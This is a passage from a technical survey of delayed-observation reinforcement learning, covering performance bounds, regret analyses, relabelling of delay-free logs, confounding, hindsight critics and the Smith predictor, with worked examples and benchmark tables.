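The controller picks the best action for each possible state in the left part, but must pick one action for all of them in the right part. For the coin, the difference is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ per step, which adds up to the 3 lost points. The bound's other term measures how differently the best delayed and undelayed policies distribute their visits over augmented states, which matters when actions affect later states.

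Most systems are more predictable than a fair coin. Suppose the coin stays on the same side with probability 0.95 at each step. After $\Delta$ steps it shows the observed side with probability $(1 + 0.9^\Delta)/2$, where 0.9 is $2 \times 0.95 - 1$, not the discount factor.

| Delay in steps | Chance that the side is unchanged | Best action | Best value | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | observed side | 9.50 | 0.50 |
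| 2 | 90.5% | observed side | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 82.8% | observed side | 8.28 | 1.72 |
| 8 | 71.5% | observed side | 7.15 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 59.3% | safe action | 7.00 | 3.00 |

The loss grows with the delay until the observation is no longer worth using, and then it stops growing.

Few papers measure the unavoidable loss. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* measures it for a task with 20 states and 10 steps per episode. At the longest constant delay, the loss was 0.21 when moves were nearly deterministic and 0.33 when they were noisier. These numbers are hard to interpret because, as the paper defines the task, one action is best in every state, so a policy that always took it would need no observations and should lose nothing. The measured loss may come from the random actions that precede each test run.

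### Imitating an expert that has no delay

Delayed Imitation with Dataset Aggregation (DIDA), the algorithm in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, starts with an expert trained without delay. In the first round, the expert controls a delay-free simulator. DIDA pairs each expert action with the augmented state that a delayed policy would have had at that moment, and trains a network on these pairs. From the second round on, the network controls the simulator using its augmented state. DIDA pairs each augmented state with the action the expert would have taken given the current state, and adds these pairs to the dataset before training again.

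The delayed policy therefore gets corrections in the states that its own mistakes lead to, which makes DIDA an online method. The paper comes closest to offline learning in a currency-trading task with a 10-second delay that uses historical exchange rates. Replaying these rates works if the trader's orders don't move the price, but a robot's actions do change its next state. The researchers used 2018 data to select a training round that did not overfit, and the policies stayed profitable on 2019 data.

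Since one augmented state can precede several present states, the network learns to mix the expert's answers:

$$\tilde\pi_b(a \mid x) = \int b(s \mid x)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)\,ds$$

This amounts to drawing a state from the belief and doing what the expert $\pi_E$ would do there. With the fair coin, the expert always matches, so the imitator never learns the safe action. It picks L half the time and R half the time and earns 5. With the sticky coin, it picks the observed side with the probability that the coin is currently on that side. It earns 8.28 at a delay of 2 steps, the same as a policy that always picks the observed side earns at a delay of 4 steps. The paper acknowledges that a policy of this form can be suboptimal.

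Its performance bound compares this policy with the expert:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid x)}\big[V^{\pi_E}(s)\big] - V^{\tilde\pi_b}(x) \;\le\; \frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\,\sigma_b^x$$

The left side is the loss from augmented state $x$ onwards. On the right, $\sigma_b^x$ is the spread of the belief: the average distance between two states drawn independently from it, taken over the augmented states that the delayed policy goes on to visit. The two smoothness constants have the following meanings:

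- $L_\pi$ limits how fast the expert's behaviour changes with the state. If two states are one unit apart, the expert's action distributions in them are at most $L_\pi$ apart.
- $L_Q$ limits how fast the expert's Q-value changes when the state or the action changes.

The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A controller $a = -0.8\,s$ has $L_\pi = 0.8$.

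Loss therefore occurs only when the present state is uncertain, the expert reacts to the uncertain part, and a wrong action lowers the return. In the fair-coin environment, with any two states or actions one unit apart, $L_\pi$ is 1, the Q-value changes by at most 1 between actions, and the spread is 0.5. The bound is then 5, which equals the imitator's loss.

The paper derives two simpler versions of the general bound. In the first, if the state moves by at most $L_T$ per step on average, the loss is at most $2\Delta L_T L_Q L_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. This grows linearly with the delay, but it stays positive in a deterministic system, where the true loss is zero. The second replaces $\sigma_b^x$ with twice the average standard deviation of the belief, and it is zero for deterministic dynamics. The paper also constructs systems in which every delayed policy loses at least 0.8 times that standard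 deviation, multiplied by the same constants, so the general bound is within a factor of about 2.5 of the best possible.

An older result quoted in the paper shows how easily such bounds become useless. It applies to systems in which each action has one main outcome with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Treating that outcome as certain causes an error of at most $\gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rewards up to 1, this bound is 99, while the highest return any policy could achieve is 100.

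DIDA's bound suggests imitating a smooth expert. A smoother expert may achieve a lower return without delay, but a delayed policy that imitates it loses less. The experiments therefore used experts trained with SAC, which tends to produce smooth policies.

### Two bounds that DT-CORL borrows

Zhan and colleagues take two inequalities from Wu and colleagues, who use a task with a short delay to help train a policy for a long one. Let $\pi_\tau$ be the policy for the shorter delay, with values $V_\tau$ and $Q_\tau$, and let $\pi$ be the policy for the full delay, with value $Q$. From the augmented state $x$, the belief gives a distribution over $x_\tau$, the augmented state that the shorter delay would have provided. For actions $a$ drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$,

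$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_\tau(x_\tau) - Q_\tau(x_\tau, a)\big] \le L_Q\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\pi_\tau(\cdot\mid x_\tau),\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\tau(x_\tau, a) - Q(x, a)\big] \le \frac{\gamma L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\pi_\tau(\cdot\mid \hat x_\tau),\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat x))\big]$$

The first inequality bounds the loss from letting the more delayed policy choose a single action. The second bounds the loss from following that policy from the next step on, so it averages over the augmented states $\hat x$ that the policy visits later. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front is $99\,L_Q$.

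When the shorter delay is zero, $x_\tau$ is the current state, so the inequalities relate a delayed policy to an ordinary policy that acts on states. DT-CORL needs this relation to train in the original state space. Under deterministic dynamics, the two policies can agree exactly, and both right-hand sides are zero.

Under random dynamics, similarity to the undelayed policy is an imperfect measure of quality. With the fair coin and the same distances as before, the policy that guesses has a second bound of 4.5 and a true loss of 4.5 from the next step on. The policy that plays safe has a second bound of 9 and a true loss of only 2.7. Its bound is larger, even though it is the better policy, because it behaves less like the undelayed expert.

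How much this matters on robots is uncertain. Wu and colleagues disturbed the actions with probability 0.1 in nine simulated tasks with a delay of 50 steps, and compared helper tasks with delays of 0 to 5 steps. A longer helper delay keeps more of the uncertainty in the critic. The best helper delay improved on a delay of zero by 16% for a four-legged robot, by 5% or less on five other tasks, and not at all on the remaining three. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the reported variation was several times the improvement. These results suggest a small benefit, but they cover only a small part of the range, since no helper delay was longer than 5 of the 50 steps.

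### Is the smoothness assumption realistic?

All these bounds need a finite $L_Q$. A standard result provides one from the smoothness of the system and the policy:

$$L_Q = \frac{L_r}{1 - \gamma L_P(1 + L_\pi)}, \qquad \text{provided that } \gamma L_P(1+L_\pi) < 1$$

Here $L_P$ limits how far apart two next-state distributions can be, relative to the distance between the preceding states plus the distance between the actions taken in them. $L_r$ does the same for rewards. Wu et al. and Zhan et al. both call these smoothness assumptions mild.

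The condition is severe. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_\pi = 1$, it requires $L_P$ to be below about 0.505, so differences between states must roughly halve at every step even without correction by the controller. The integrator $s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)$ already has $L_P = 1$. With its gain of 0.8 the product is 1.78, and the condition would hold only if the gain were below about 0.01. Most machines have the same problem, because if two copies start in slightly different positions and receive the same command, they usually differ by about as much one control step later. Running the controller faster does not help, since the state then changes even less per step.

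Yet the integrator's Q-function is smooth. If the reward is $-|s|$, the true $L_Q$ at a gain of 0.8 is about 2.2. The condition fails anyway because it adds up worst cases regardless of their direction. Two runs that are one unit apart receive corrections that differ by 0.8, which bring the runs to within 0.2 of each other, but adding the magnitudes gives 1.8. The condition is therefore sufficient for a smooth Q-function but not necessary. The bounds themselves assume only that $L_Q$ exists, and DIDA's needs smoothness only with respect to the action. They can still hold when the condition fails, but the formula no longer gives a value of $L_Q$ to put into them.

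The problem is worse for walking robots, because two nearly identical states can have very different successors. A foot that just touches the ground stops, while a foot one millimetre higher keeps moving. Simulating the ground as slightly soft replaces this jump with a steep but continuous change, which makes $L_P$ finite but large. In Hopper, a fall also ends the episode, and a tiny change in an action can decide whether the robot falls. This creates a true discontinuity, so no finite $L_Q$ is valid.

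A perfect predictor in a deterministic simulator could still avoid the loss, because it gives the right state, contacts included, and the policy can act on that state as if there were no delay. Smoothness matters when the prediction is slightly wrong, as any learned prediction will be. In mid-flight, a small error in the estimated foot height may hardly affect the best action, but near touchdown it can lead to a different one. The spread of the belief and the sharpness of the policy do cause loss, as the bounds indicate, but the bounds cannot be used to predict a score for Hopper. Zhan and colleagues also test their method on hand tasks that they describe as having discontinuous contacts, and on those tasks the support for the method has to come from experiments.

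### How much data does a delayed learner need?

Theorists usually evaluate learning by regret, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. Under delay, they compare the learner with the best policy that has the same delay. In the fair-coin environment, a learner that earns 7 has no regret, although an undelayed policy would earn 10. Regret therefore measures only the part of the loss that a delayed policy could avoid.

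For finite systems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* gives an algorithm whose regret grows, up to logarithmic factors and for large $K$, as

$$D^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3 S A K}$$

where $D$ is the longest delay plus one. The average shortfall per episode falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so four times as many episodes halve it. The important point is that the formula contains $A$ and not $A^\Delta$. There are exponentially many augmented states, but the algorithm never has to learn about each one separately. It estimates the one-step transitions of the original system and the distribution of the delays, and assembles the augmented dynamics from them.

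The paper also proves that every learner's regret must grow at least as fast as $H\sqrt{DSAK}$ on some system. Doubling $D$ multiplies the upper bound by about 5.7 and the lower bound by about 1.4, and the actual growth rate between them is unknown. Finding the best delayed policy can also take time exponential in the delay, even when the dynamics are known. The general problem is NP-hard, although nearly deterministic systems are easier.

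Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about learners that treat each augmented state as separate. They estimate that replacing the full delay with a shorter one reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}|^{\Delta-\Delta_\tau}$, but concede that a formal result is hard to derive. The formula they start from grows only with the logarithm of the number of state–action pairs, so the exponential factor follows only if each round of updates has to sample every pair. The contrast with the regret bound suggests that the exponential growth comes from ignoring how augmented states are related, not from delay alone.

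Observations that never arrive are harder to handle than late ones, because the learner cannot fill in the missing states afterwards. If each observation arrives with probability at least $\lambda_0$, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* proves a regret bound that grows as $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$, multiplied by about $1/\lambda_0^2$ when $\lambda_0$ is small. The factor is squared because estimating a transition requires observing two states in a row, which at $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ happens for only about one transition in a hundred.

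*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) studies the case where the chosen action affects the chance of seeing the next state, as when a doctor chooses between an invasive test and a safer but less informative one. It assumes that transitions and rewards are linear in $d$ known features. The algorithm's regret, again measured against the best policy under the same limits on observation, grows as $\sqrt{Kd^3(1-\gamma)^{-3}}$, which is the known rate for such systems with full observation. In his survey, Alves Neto cites regret analyses of stale and missing observations as evidence that efficient learning remains possible.

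All these learners explore, which is impossible with a fixed log. One can still assemble delayed dynamics from the one-step transitions in a delay-free log, but only for the states and actions it contains.

Zhan and colleagues expect the advantage of using beliefs instead of augmented states to also hold offline, but they offer no proof and leave tight offline bounds as an open problem. The usual proofs assume that the log covers all relevant states and actions evenly, that Q-values are linear in known features, and that rewards are bounded. Zhan and colleagues say these assumptions do not hold in their setting. The expert log for Hopper, for instance, comes from a policy that rarely stumbles, so it contains few examples of how to recover after a late correction tips the robot forward.

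## Can delayed training data be made from delay-free logs?

A delay-free log lists every state and action in order, so it also contains the information a delayed controller would have had at each step. Relabelling recovers this information by pairing each logged action with an older state and the actions in between. Here are five example rows from a log of the cart that ignores one nonzero command in ten. The behaviour policy steers the cart towards position 0, and the reward is minus the cart's distance from 0.

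| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cart ignored the command at step 1. For a delay of two steps, relabelling turns the five rows into three training examples:

| Step | Old state | Actions since then | Target action | Reward | Next augmented state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −1, −1 | −1 | −2 | (2, −1, −1) |
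| 3 | 2 | −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | (2, −1, −1) |
| 4 | 2 | −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | (1, −1, 0) |

At step 2, the old state comes from step 0, the two actions from steps 0 and 1, and the target action and reward from step 2. Steps 0 and 1 give no examples because the log has no state from two steps earlier. Behaviour cloning needs only the augmented state and the target action, while CQL also uses the reward and the next augmented state. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025) train both algorithms on augmented states as baselines for their own method in *Adapting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Delays*, another version of the DT-CORL paper.

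Relabelling produces exactly the augmented states that a delayed controller would have had at each step if it had issued the same five commands and the cart had responded in the same way. However, a delayed controller might not have issued the same commands. The augmented states at steps 3 and 4 are identical, but the behaviour policy chose −1 at step 3 and 0 at step 4 because it observed the cart's current position, which was 1 and then 0.

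### The input grows, but the data do not

At a delay of 16 steps, only 11 of the 59 numbers in Hopper's input describe the state, and only 17 of the 113 in HalfCheetah's. The rest are past actions. Relabelling a million rows still gives only about a million examples, which cover the larger input space much more thinly. The function is also harder to learn, because the network has to account for 16 steps of physics to choose an action.

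Zhan and colleagues also warn that treating the action history as just another part of the input can discard information about its order and encourage overfitting.

### The action histories come from an undelayed policy

The log may not show how to respond to the action histories that a delayed policy produces, even when there is no randomness. In the earlier example with $s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)$ and the logged policy $a = -0.8\,s$, a run from position 1 has the actions −0.8, −0.16 and −0.032. With a delay of two steps, the relabelled input is (1, −0.8, −0.16) and the target is −0.032. Every other example in the log is a multiple of this one, so at least three rules fit the data perfectly:

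| Rule | What it does under delay, starting at 1 with no earlier actions |
|---|---|
| $a(t) = -0.8\,[s(t-2) + a(t-2) + a(t-1)]$ | Works out the present position and performs as well as without delay |
| $a(t) = 0.2\,a(t-1)$ | Never moves, because its last action was zero |
| $a(t) = -0.032\,s(t-2)$ | Approaches zero by about 3% per step, instead of 80% |

All three rules have zero error on the training data and would have zero error on held-out runs from the same log. If the behaviour policy had varied its actions at random, the first rule would fit better than the other two, because only that rule accounts for where those actions moved the system. A log with varied actions is therefore more useful for relabelling than one from a perfectly consistent controller.

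Ramstedt and colleagues handle mismatched histories in an online algorithm. Because a new action cannot affect any observation that arrives within the next $\Delta$ steps, their algorithm can take a short stretch of recorded experience, replace its actions with ones the current policy would choose, and keep the recorded observations. The same replacement would be valid in a relabelled log from a deterministic system. But the resulting augmented state may have a history that is not in the log, and an offline learner cannot collect new experience to check the critic's value for that state.

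### The behaviour policy knew the present state

Relabelling also hides the information that the behaviour policy used to choose its action. In the fair-coin environment, where the safe action always pays 0.7 and guessing averages 0.5, suppose the behaviour policy sees each toss. It matches the coin 80% of the time and plays safe otherwise. After relabelling with a delay of one step, the input contains only the previous toss and the previous action. A thousand rows look like this on average:

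| Action | Rows | Average reward in the relabelled log | Average reward for a delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 400 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| R | 400 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 200 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A learner trained on these rows chooses L or R over the safe action. It predicts a total of 10 but earns 5, when playing safe would have earned 7. The log contains no row in which the policy chose L while the coin showed R, so nothing corrects the estimate. A longer log wouldn't help, because its averages would be the same. CQL doesn't help either, because it lowers the values of actions missing from the data, and L is common in the data.

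A few random actions in the log would not be enough. Suppose the behaviour policy, whenever it does not play safe, guesses at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise matches the coin. L's apparent average reward is then $1 - \varepsilon/2$, which is below 0.7 only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.6.

A hidden variable that affects both the action and its outcome is a confounder. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that a confounder can create a spurious association between actions and rewards, so the logged relationship no longer gives the effect of taking an action. The paper's logs lack the confounder, as do those in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022), where the behaviour policy sees states that the dataset omits. The 2022 paper warns that applying ordinary offline algorithms to such data causes non-negligible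 bias.

The bias in relabelled data affects the apparent dynamics as well as the rewards. Every time the behaviour policy chose L, the next augmented state shows that the coin was on L. The rows are therefore indistinguishable from a log of a different environment, where choosing L makes the coin land on L and always choosing L would earn 10. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that different confounded decision problems can produce identical offline data. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) treats this ambiguity as a separate source of error in offline learning and shows that models compatible with the same log can give very different reward estimates for a new policy.

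Relabelling has an advantage over the cases in this literature because the delay-free log still contains the hidden variable, the present state. It is missing only from the policy's input, so a training algorithm can use it elsewhere.

### Past actions can reveal too much

With delays of two steps or more, the action history can contain information that a delayed policy would not have. Suppose the behaviour policy always matches the current toss in the sticky version of the coin, which stays on the same side with probability 0.95. With a delay of two steps, the relabelled input contains the toss from two steps ago and the last two actions. The most recent action reveals the toss from one step ago, which makes the older toss irrelevant.

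A perfect clone therefore learns to repeat the last action 95% of the time and ignore the observation. At deployment, the clone chose the last action itself, so that action gives no information about the coin. If it starts with random actions, it matches the coin half the time and earns 5. An imitator using the correct belief would earn 8.28 at the same delay.

The same problem can affect a model trained to predict the present state directly from relabelled inputs. On the log, it would predict correctly 95% of the time from the last action, but that action would be useless at deployment. A model fitted to single transitions avoids this because each logged state contains everything the behaviour policy knew. Applying such a model once per step of delay gives the correct belief. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) shows that conventional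 model learning is inconsistent when the log omits the context that guided the behaviour policy. Its correction uses observable proxies for the missing context, but a delay-free log doesn't need this correction if its states are complete.

### Imitating an expert who knows more

Imitation learning has the same difficulty when the imitator observes less than the expert. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) calls this mismatch the imitation gap and points out that the expert never demonstrates the exploration the imitator needs.

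*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a simple example, 1D-Lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of cells numbered $-N$ to $N$, with the goal at one end. The teacher is given the goal's location and walks straight there. The student sees only $i$ cells in each direction, so the best clone steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. With $N = 10$ and $i = 1$, that takes 81 steps on average. Walking in one direction would bring an end into view in 9 steps, but the clone doesn't learn to search this way because the teacher never needs to search. The clone averages the teacher's behaviour over the information it lacks, which is also why it guesses in the coin example.

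*IGDrivSim* (2024) tests a similar case in a maze where the expert always sees the goal and the imitator sees it only when it is close. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the imitator's limited view did better than a clone of the expert.

The gap largely disappears when the student has enough information. *RAIL* (2026) reruns four imitation methods, including behaviour cloning, after giving the students information that matches the teacher's. All four methods match or approach the teacher in all four environments. In the running-robot environment, the teacher receives the state while the student receives a stack of camera images. The student's input can therefore take a different form from the teacher's, provided it contains the same information.

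### Why deterministic dynamics remove the bias

Under deterministic dynamics, the augmented state determines the present state. The relabelled input therefore contains all the information available to the behaviour policy, and the policy's actions provide no further information about the present state.

Lee and colleagues prove this with a function $f$ that maps each augmented state to the present state it implies. For every action $a$,

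$$r_\Delta(x, a) = r(f(x), a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x') = s'$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the expected reward given the augmented state, $x'$ is the next augmented state, and $s'$ is the state that follows $f(x)$ under action $a$. Each relabelled transition is then an ordinary transition written in different coordinates. Zhan and colleagues draw the same conclusion and use the logged rewards directly when the dynamics are deterministic.

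Making delayed training data from delay-free logs requires the logged state to be complete. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) hides the thigh-joint angle from an agent learning Hopper online, while the controller that produced its offline data saw all 11 numbers in the state. Adding good offline data did not solve the problem this caused, and neither did state values learned by CQL.

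Real machines are never perfectly deterministic, so it matters how much noise an algorithm can tolerate. Lee and colleagues tested this online, at a delay of 10 steps, with an algorithm that is exact only for deterministic systems. The algorithm trains a policy on delay-free transitions and aligns a delayed policy with it. When they added random noise to the robots' actions with a standard deviation of 5% of the maximum action, the algorithm kept 90% to 100% of its noise-free return on five robots. At 10% noise, it kept 65% to 84%, and a competing algorithm kept 69% to 89%, so much of the loss may come from the noise itself.

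Small motor noise is a mild test, however. A recorded driver who brakes for a pedestrian reacts to something that may be impossible to predict from earlier observations and driving commands. After relabelling, the log pairs the braking with an observation from a moment earlier, when the road was clear.

### Scores of relabelled learners

Zhan and colleagues trained relabelled behaviour cloning and CQL on the locomotion logs and tested them under constant delays. Each cell gives the normalised returns at delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps, averaged over three training runs.

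| Robot | Log | Relabelled cloning | Relabelled CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 65.3 / 52.1 / 46.5 | 67.7 / 66.2 / 21.1 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 25.8 / 28.0 / 21.7 | 85.7 / 5.1 / 4.0 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 93.3 / 89.5 / 49.2 | 101.7 / 60.9 / 17.1 |
| Hopper | Expert | 110.9 / 103.6 / 68.7 | 112.9 / 83.5 / 8.5 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 66.1 / 51.6 / 14.0 | 75.8 / 31.2 / 13.0 |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 26.1 / 13.5 / 7.5 | 48.5 / 8.0 / 3.1 |
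| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 105.7 / 53.3 / 12.2 | 84.4 / 27.7 / 1.4 |
| Walker2d | Expert | 108.6 / 95.4 / 12.1 | 108.7 / 34.8 / 6.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 23.1 / 5.0 / 3.6 | 24.2 / 3.8 / 3.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 21.7 / 4.2 / 5.2 | 9.2 / 2.0 / 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 20.5 / 5.4 / 5.1 | 7.4 / 2.8 / 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert | 6.9 / 5.0 / 4.2 | 3.6 / 3.7 / 3.6 |

Relabelling recovers most of the loss on Hopper at the shortest delay. At 4 steps, CQL scored 7 to 9 unmodified and 68 to 113 after relabelling. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the delay grows. Even with relabelling, CQL's score on Hopper's medium-replay log fell from 85.7 at 4 steps to 5.1 at 8, and cloning's score on Walker2d's expert log fell from 95.4 at 8 steps to 12.1 at 16.

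CQL usually scores higher than cloning at a delay of 4 steps, but cloning scores higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons at 16 steps. Cloning probably does better at the longer delay because CQL relies on a critic to estimate values. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between reconstructed and real delayed trajectories makes these estimates unstable, and cloning doesn't use them. On Hopper's medium log, cloning still scores 46.5 at 16 steps, about the same as the controllers that produced the log.

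Input size cannot explain all of the results. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have states and actions of the same size, so their relabelled inputs are also the same size at every delay. Yet at a delay of 4 steps, cloning on the expert log scores 108.6 on Walker2d and 6.9 on HalfCheetah. Four steps last 32 ms in Walker2d and 200 ms in HalfCheetah, which gives the body far more time to move. HalfCheetah also scores lower with its expert log than with its medium log, perhaps because a faster gait leaves less room for error.

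Training on more of HalfCheetah's medium log made little difference. At a delay of 8 steps, relabelled CQL scored 2.5 when trained on a quarter of the log and 3.8 when trained on all of it.

Random delays produced nearly the same scores as constant ones, although they are only about half as long on average. Of the 72 scores in the table, 64 change by less than five points. The largest exception is CQL on Hopper's medium-replay log, which scores 52.9 under random delays of up to 8 steps and 5.1 under a constant delay of 8. Most scores may be similar because these policies treat every delay as if it were the maximum.

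Hidden information is an unlikely cause of the collapse, since the locomotion simulators are deterministic. That leaves the size of the learning problem and the undelayed action histories. Online training helps to separate these, because the histories then come from the delayed policy itself. Lee and colleagues trained SAC online on the augmented state and averaged its returns over the whole of training. As a share of what SAC achieved without delay, the results were:

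| Robot | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 92% | 41% | 12% |
| Walker2d | 38% | 40% | 11% |
| HalfCheetah | 25% | 11% | 1% |

The online learner also fails at long delays, so the undelayed histories cannot be the whole problem. The figures include the early stages of training, so they partly reflect slow learning. They still suggest that learning from augmented states would be difficult even from a log collected under the right delay.

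### Critics that see the true state

Alternatively, the critic can be trained on the present state while the policy keeps its limited input. This works because the critic is needed only during training, when the state has already been recorded. *At Human Speed* (2018) used this argument to train a critic on the true state when the delayed action takes effect. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines an undelayed critic with a delayed policy. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (2025) applies the idea to several agents acting together, and also gives the policies delay-free observations early in training and gradually withdraws them.

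The critic with correctly aligned states that López and Cruz tested on HalfCheetah and Hopper belongs to the same family. They call the method Hindsight Critics. At the end of each online episode, they match every action with the state in which it was taken, which arrived $\Delta$ steps later. Their critic receives the old state, the true state and the action. Leaving out the extra terms that SAC adds, its target is

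$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1-\Delta},\, s_{t+1},\, a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1-\Delta})$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the delayed policy, so the critic evaluates what that policy would do. López and Cruz also tested a version that gives both the policy and the critic the past actions. The table again shows the area under the curve of return against delay (0 to 1).

| Task | SAC, old state only | Hindsight critic, old state only | SAC, with past actions | Hindsight critic, with past actions |
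|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.182 | 0.634 | 0.813 | 0.859 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.034 | 0.237 | 0.187 | 0.406 |
| Swimmer | 0.198 | 0.322 | 0.233 | 0.341 |
| Reacher | 0.509 | 0.490 | 0.862 | 0.875 |
| Walker2d | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Hopper | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.039 |

The hindsight critic achieved the best result of six algorithms on four of eight tasks when the policy's only input was the old state. On HalfCheetah, it helped more than adding past actions did, and combining the two worked better still. Without past actions, the hindsight critic performed poorly at delays of 16 steps.

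The Hopper results conflict with those of Lee and colleagues. An area of 0.034 means that SAC with past actions could reach at most 11% of the best return at a delay of 5 steps, whereas Lee and colleagues report 92% of SAC's undelayed return for essentially the same method. The two papers use different versions of Hopper and measure performance differently, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. Neither figure is therefore a reliable guide to how well augmentation works on Hopper at short delays.

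All these critics learned online, where the delayed policy's mistakes enter the training data. A delay-free log makes the alignment trivial because each row already contains the present state, but it lacks those mistakes. With the fair coin, a critic given the state would have no data on choosing L when the coin shows R. A cautious critic could still favour the safe action if it estimated a reward below 0.4 for that unlogged choice, because the safe action would then have the highest average over the two sides of the coin. The same caution fails on relabelled inputs, where choosing L looks like a common action that is always rewarded.

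## Can the present state be predicted from a stale observation?

A relabelled policy has to learn both the robot's physics and the right action in a single network. A separate predictor can instead compensate for the delay by estimating the present state, which an ordinary policy then uses to choose an action. Control engineers have separated the two tasks this way since 1957, when Otto Smith published what they now call the Smith predictor.

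### The Smith predictor

A Smith predictor runs a model of the machine alongside the machine itself. Both receive the same commands, but the model has no delay, so the controller can act on its output at once. To correct for errors in the model, the predictor compares each measurement, which is $\Delta$ steps old, with the model's output for the same moment. It adds the difference to the model's current output:

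$$\hat s(t) = m(t) + \big[s(t-\Delta) - m(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the model's state and $\hat s$ is the estimate of the present state. In the integrator $s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)$, the model moves by exactly the sum of the commands. With a delay of two steps, the estimate is therefore the old position plus the two pending actions:

$$\hat s(t) = s(t-2) + a(t-2) + a(t-1)$$

The gain of 0.8 made this system diverge when the policy acted on the old position. With the estimate as its input, and no commands before step 0, the same policy gives the following run:

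| Step | Position | Position received | Pending actions | Estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0, −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | −0.8, −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.2 | −0.16, −0.032 | 0.008 | −0.0064 |

The positions are exactly those of the delay-free run.

This example assumes a perfect model, but the method tolerates some error. If the motors deliver only 90% of each command while the model assumes 100%, the characteristic equation becomes $z^3 - 0.2z^2 - 0.08 = 0$. Its largest root is about 0.51, so in the long run the distance roughly halves at each step instead of shrinking by 80%. The swings grow again only if the motors are more than about 2.1 times as strong as the model assumes.

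Smith's formula corrects too little in systems that amplify differences, such as $s(t+1) = 1.2\,s(t) + a(t)$. Any initial mismatch between model and machine grows by 20% per step here, so the formula's correction, the mismatch from $\Delta$ steps ago, is always too small. Restarting the model from every new observation avoids the problem because it discards old mismatches. Belief models restart in this way when they predict from the latest stale observation.

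Zhan and colleagues consider their setting similar in spirit to Smith's because both use a delay-free model to prepare for a delayed machine. Smith's method needs a model of the machine in advance, whereas a belief model is learned from the log.

### Learning the predictor from a log

A belief model trains on the same relabelled inputs as before, but it learns to predict the logged present state instead of the logged action. Training therefore needs no delayed data. The data also doesn't need to come from a skilled policy, because the environment's dynamics are the same however well the policy performs.

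If the system is deterministic, the network can minimise the squared error between its prediction and the logged state. If the dynamics are random, this makes the network predict the average of the possible states. In the cart's log, the position was 2 at both step 1 and step 2, and the same two commands followed each time, but the cart ended up at 1 in one case and at 0 in the other. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5, a position the cart can never occupy. For random systems, Zhan and colleagues therefore train the network to give the logged states a high probability, which lets it represent a belief rather than a single guess.

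Some versions also use past rewards as inputs, which can leak information about the present state. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the rewards up to step $t-1$ to the augmented state to give the network more information about the dynamics. In the locomotion tasks, the reward depends largely on how far the robot moved during the step, so the latest reward reveals much of its present speed. A controller whose rewards arrive as late as its observations would not have this information. *Reinforcement Learning in Time-delay System* (Zhan, 2026), a talk that covers DT-CORL, also includes these rewards in the delayed input. The DT-CORL paper itself includes only states and actions in the input and assumes that rewards arrive late.

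### One step at a time, or all at once

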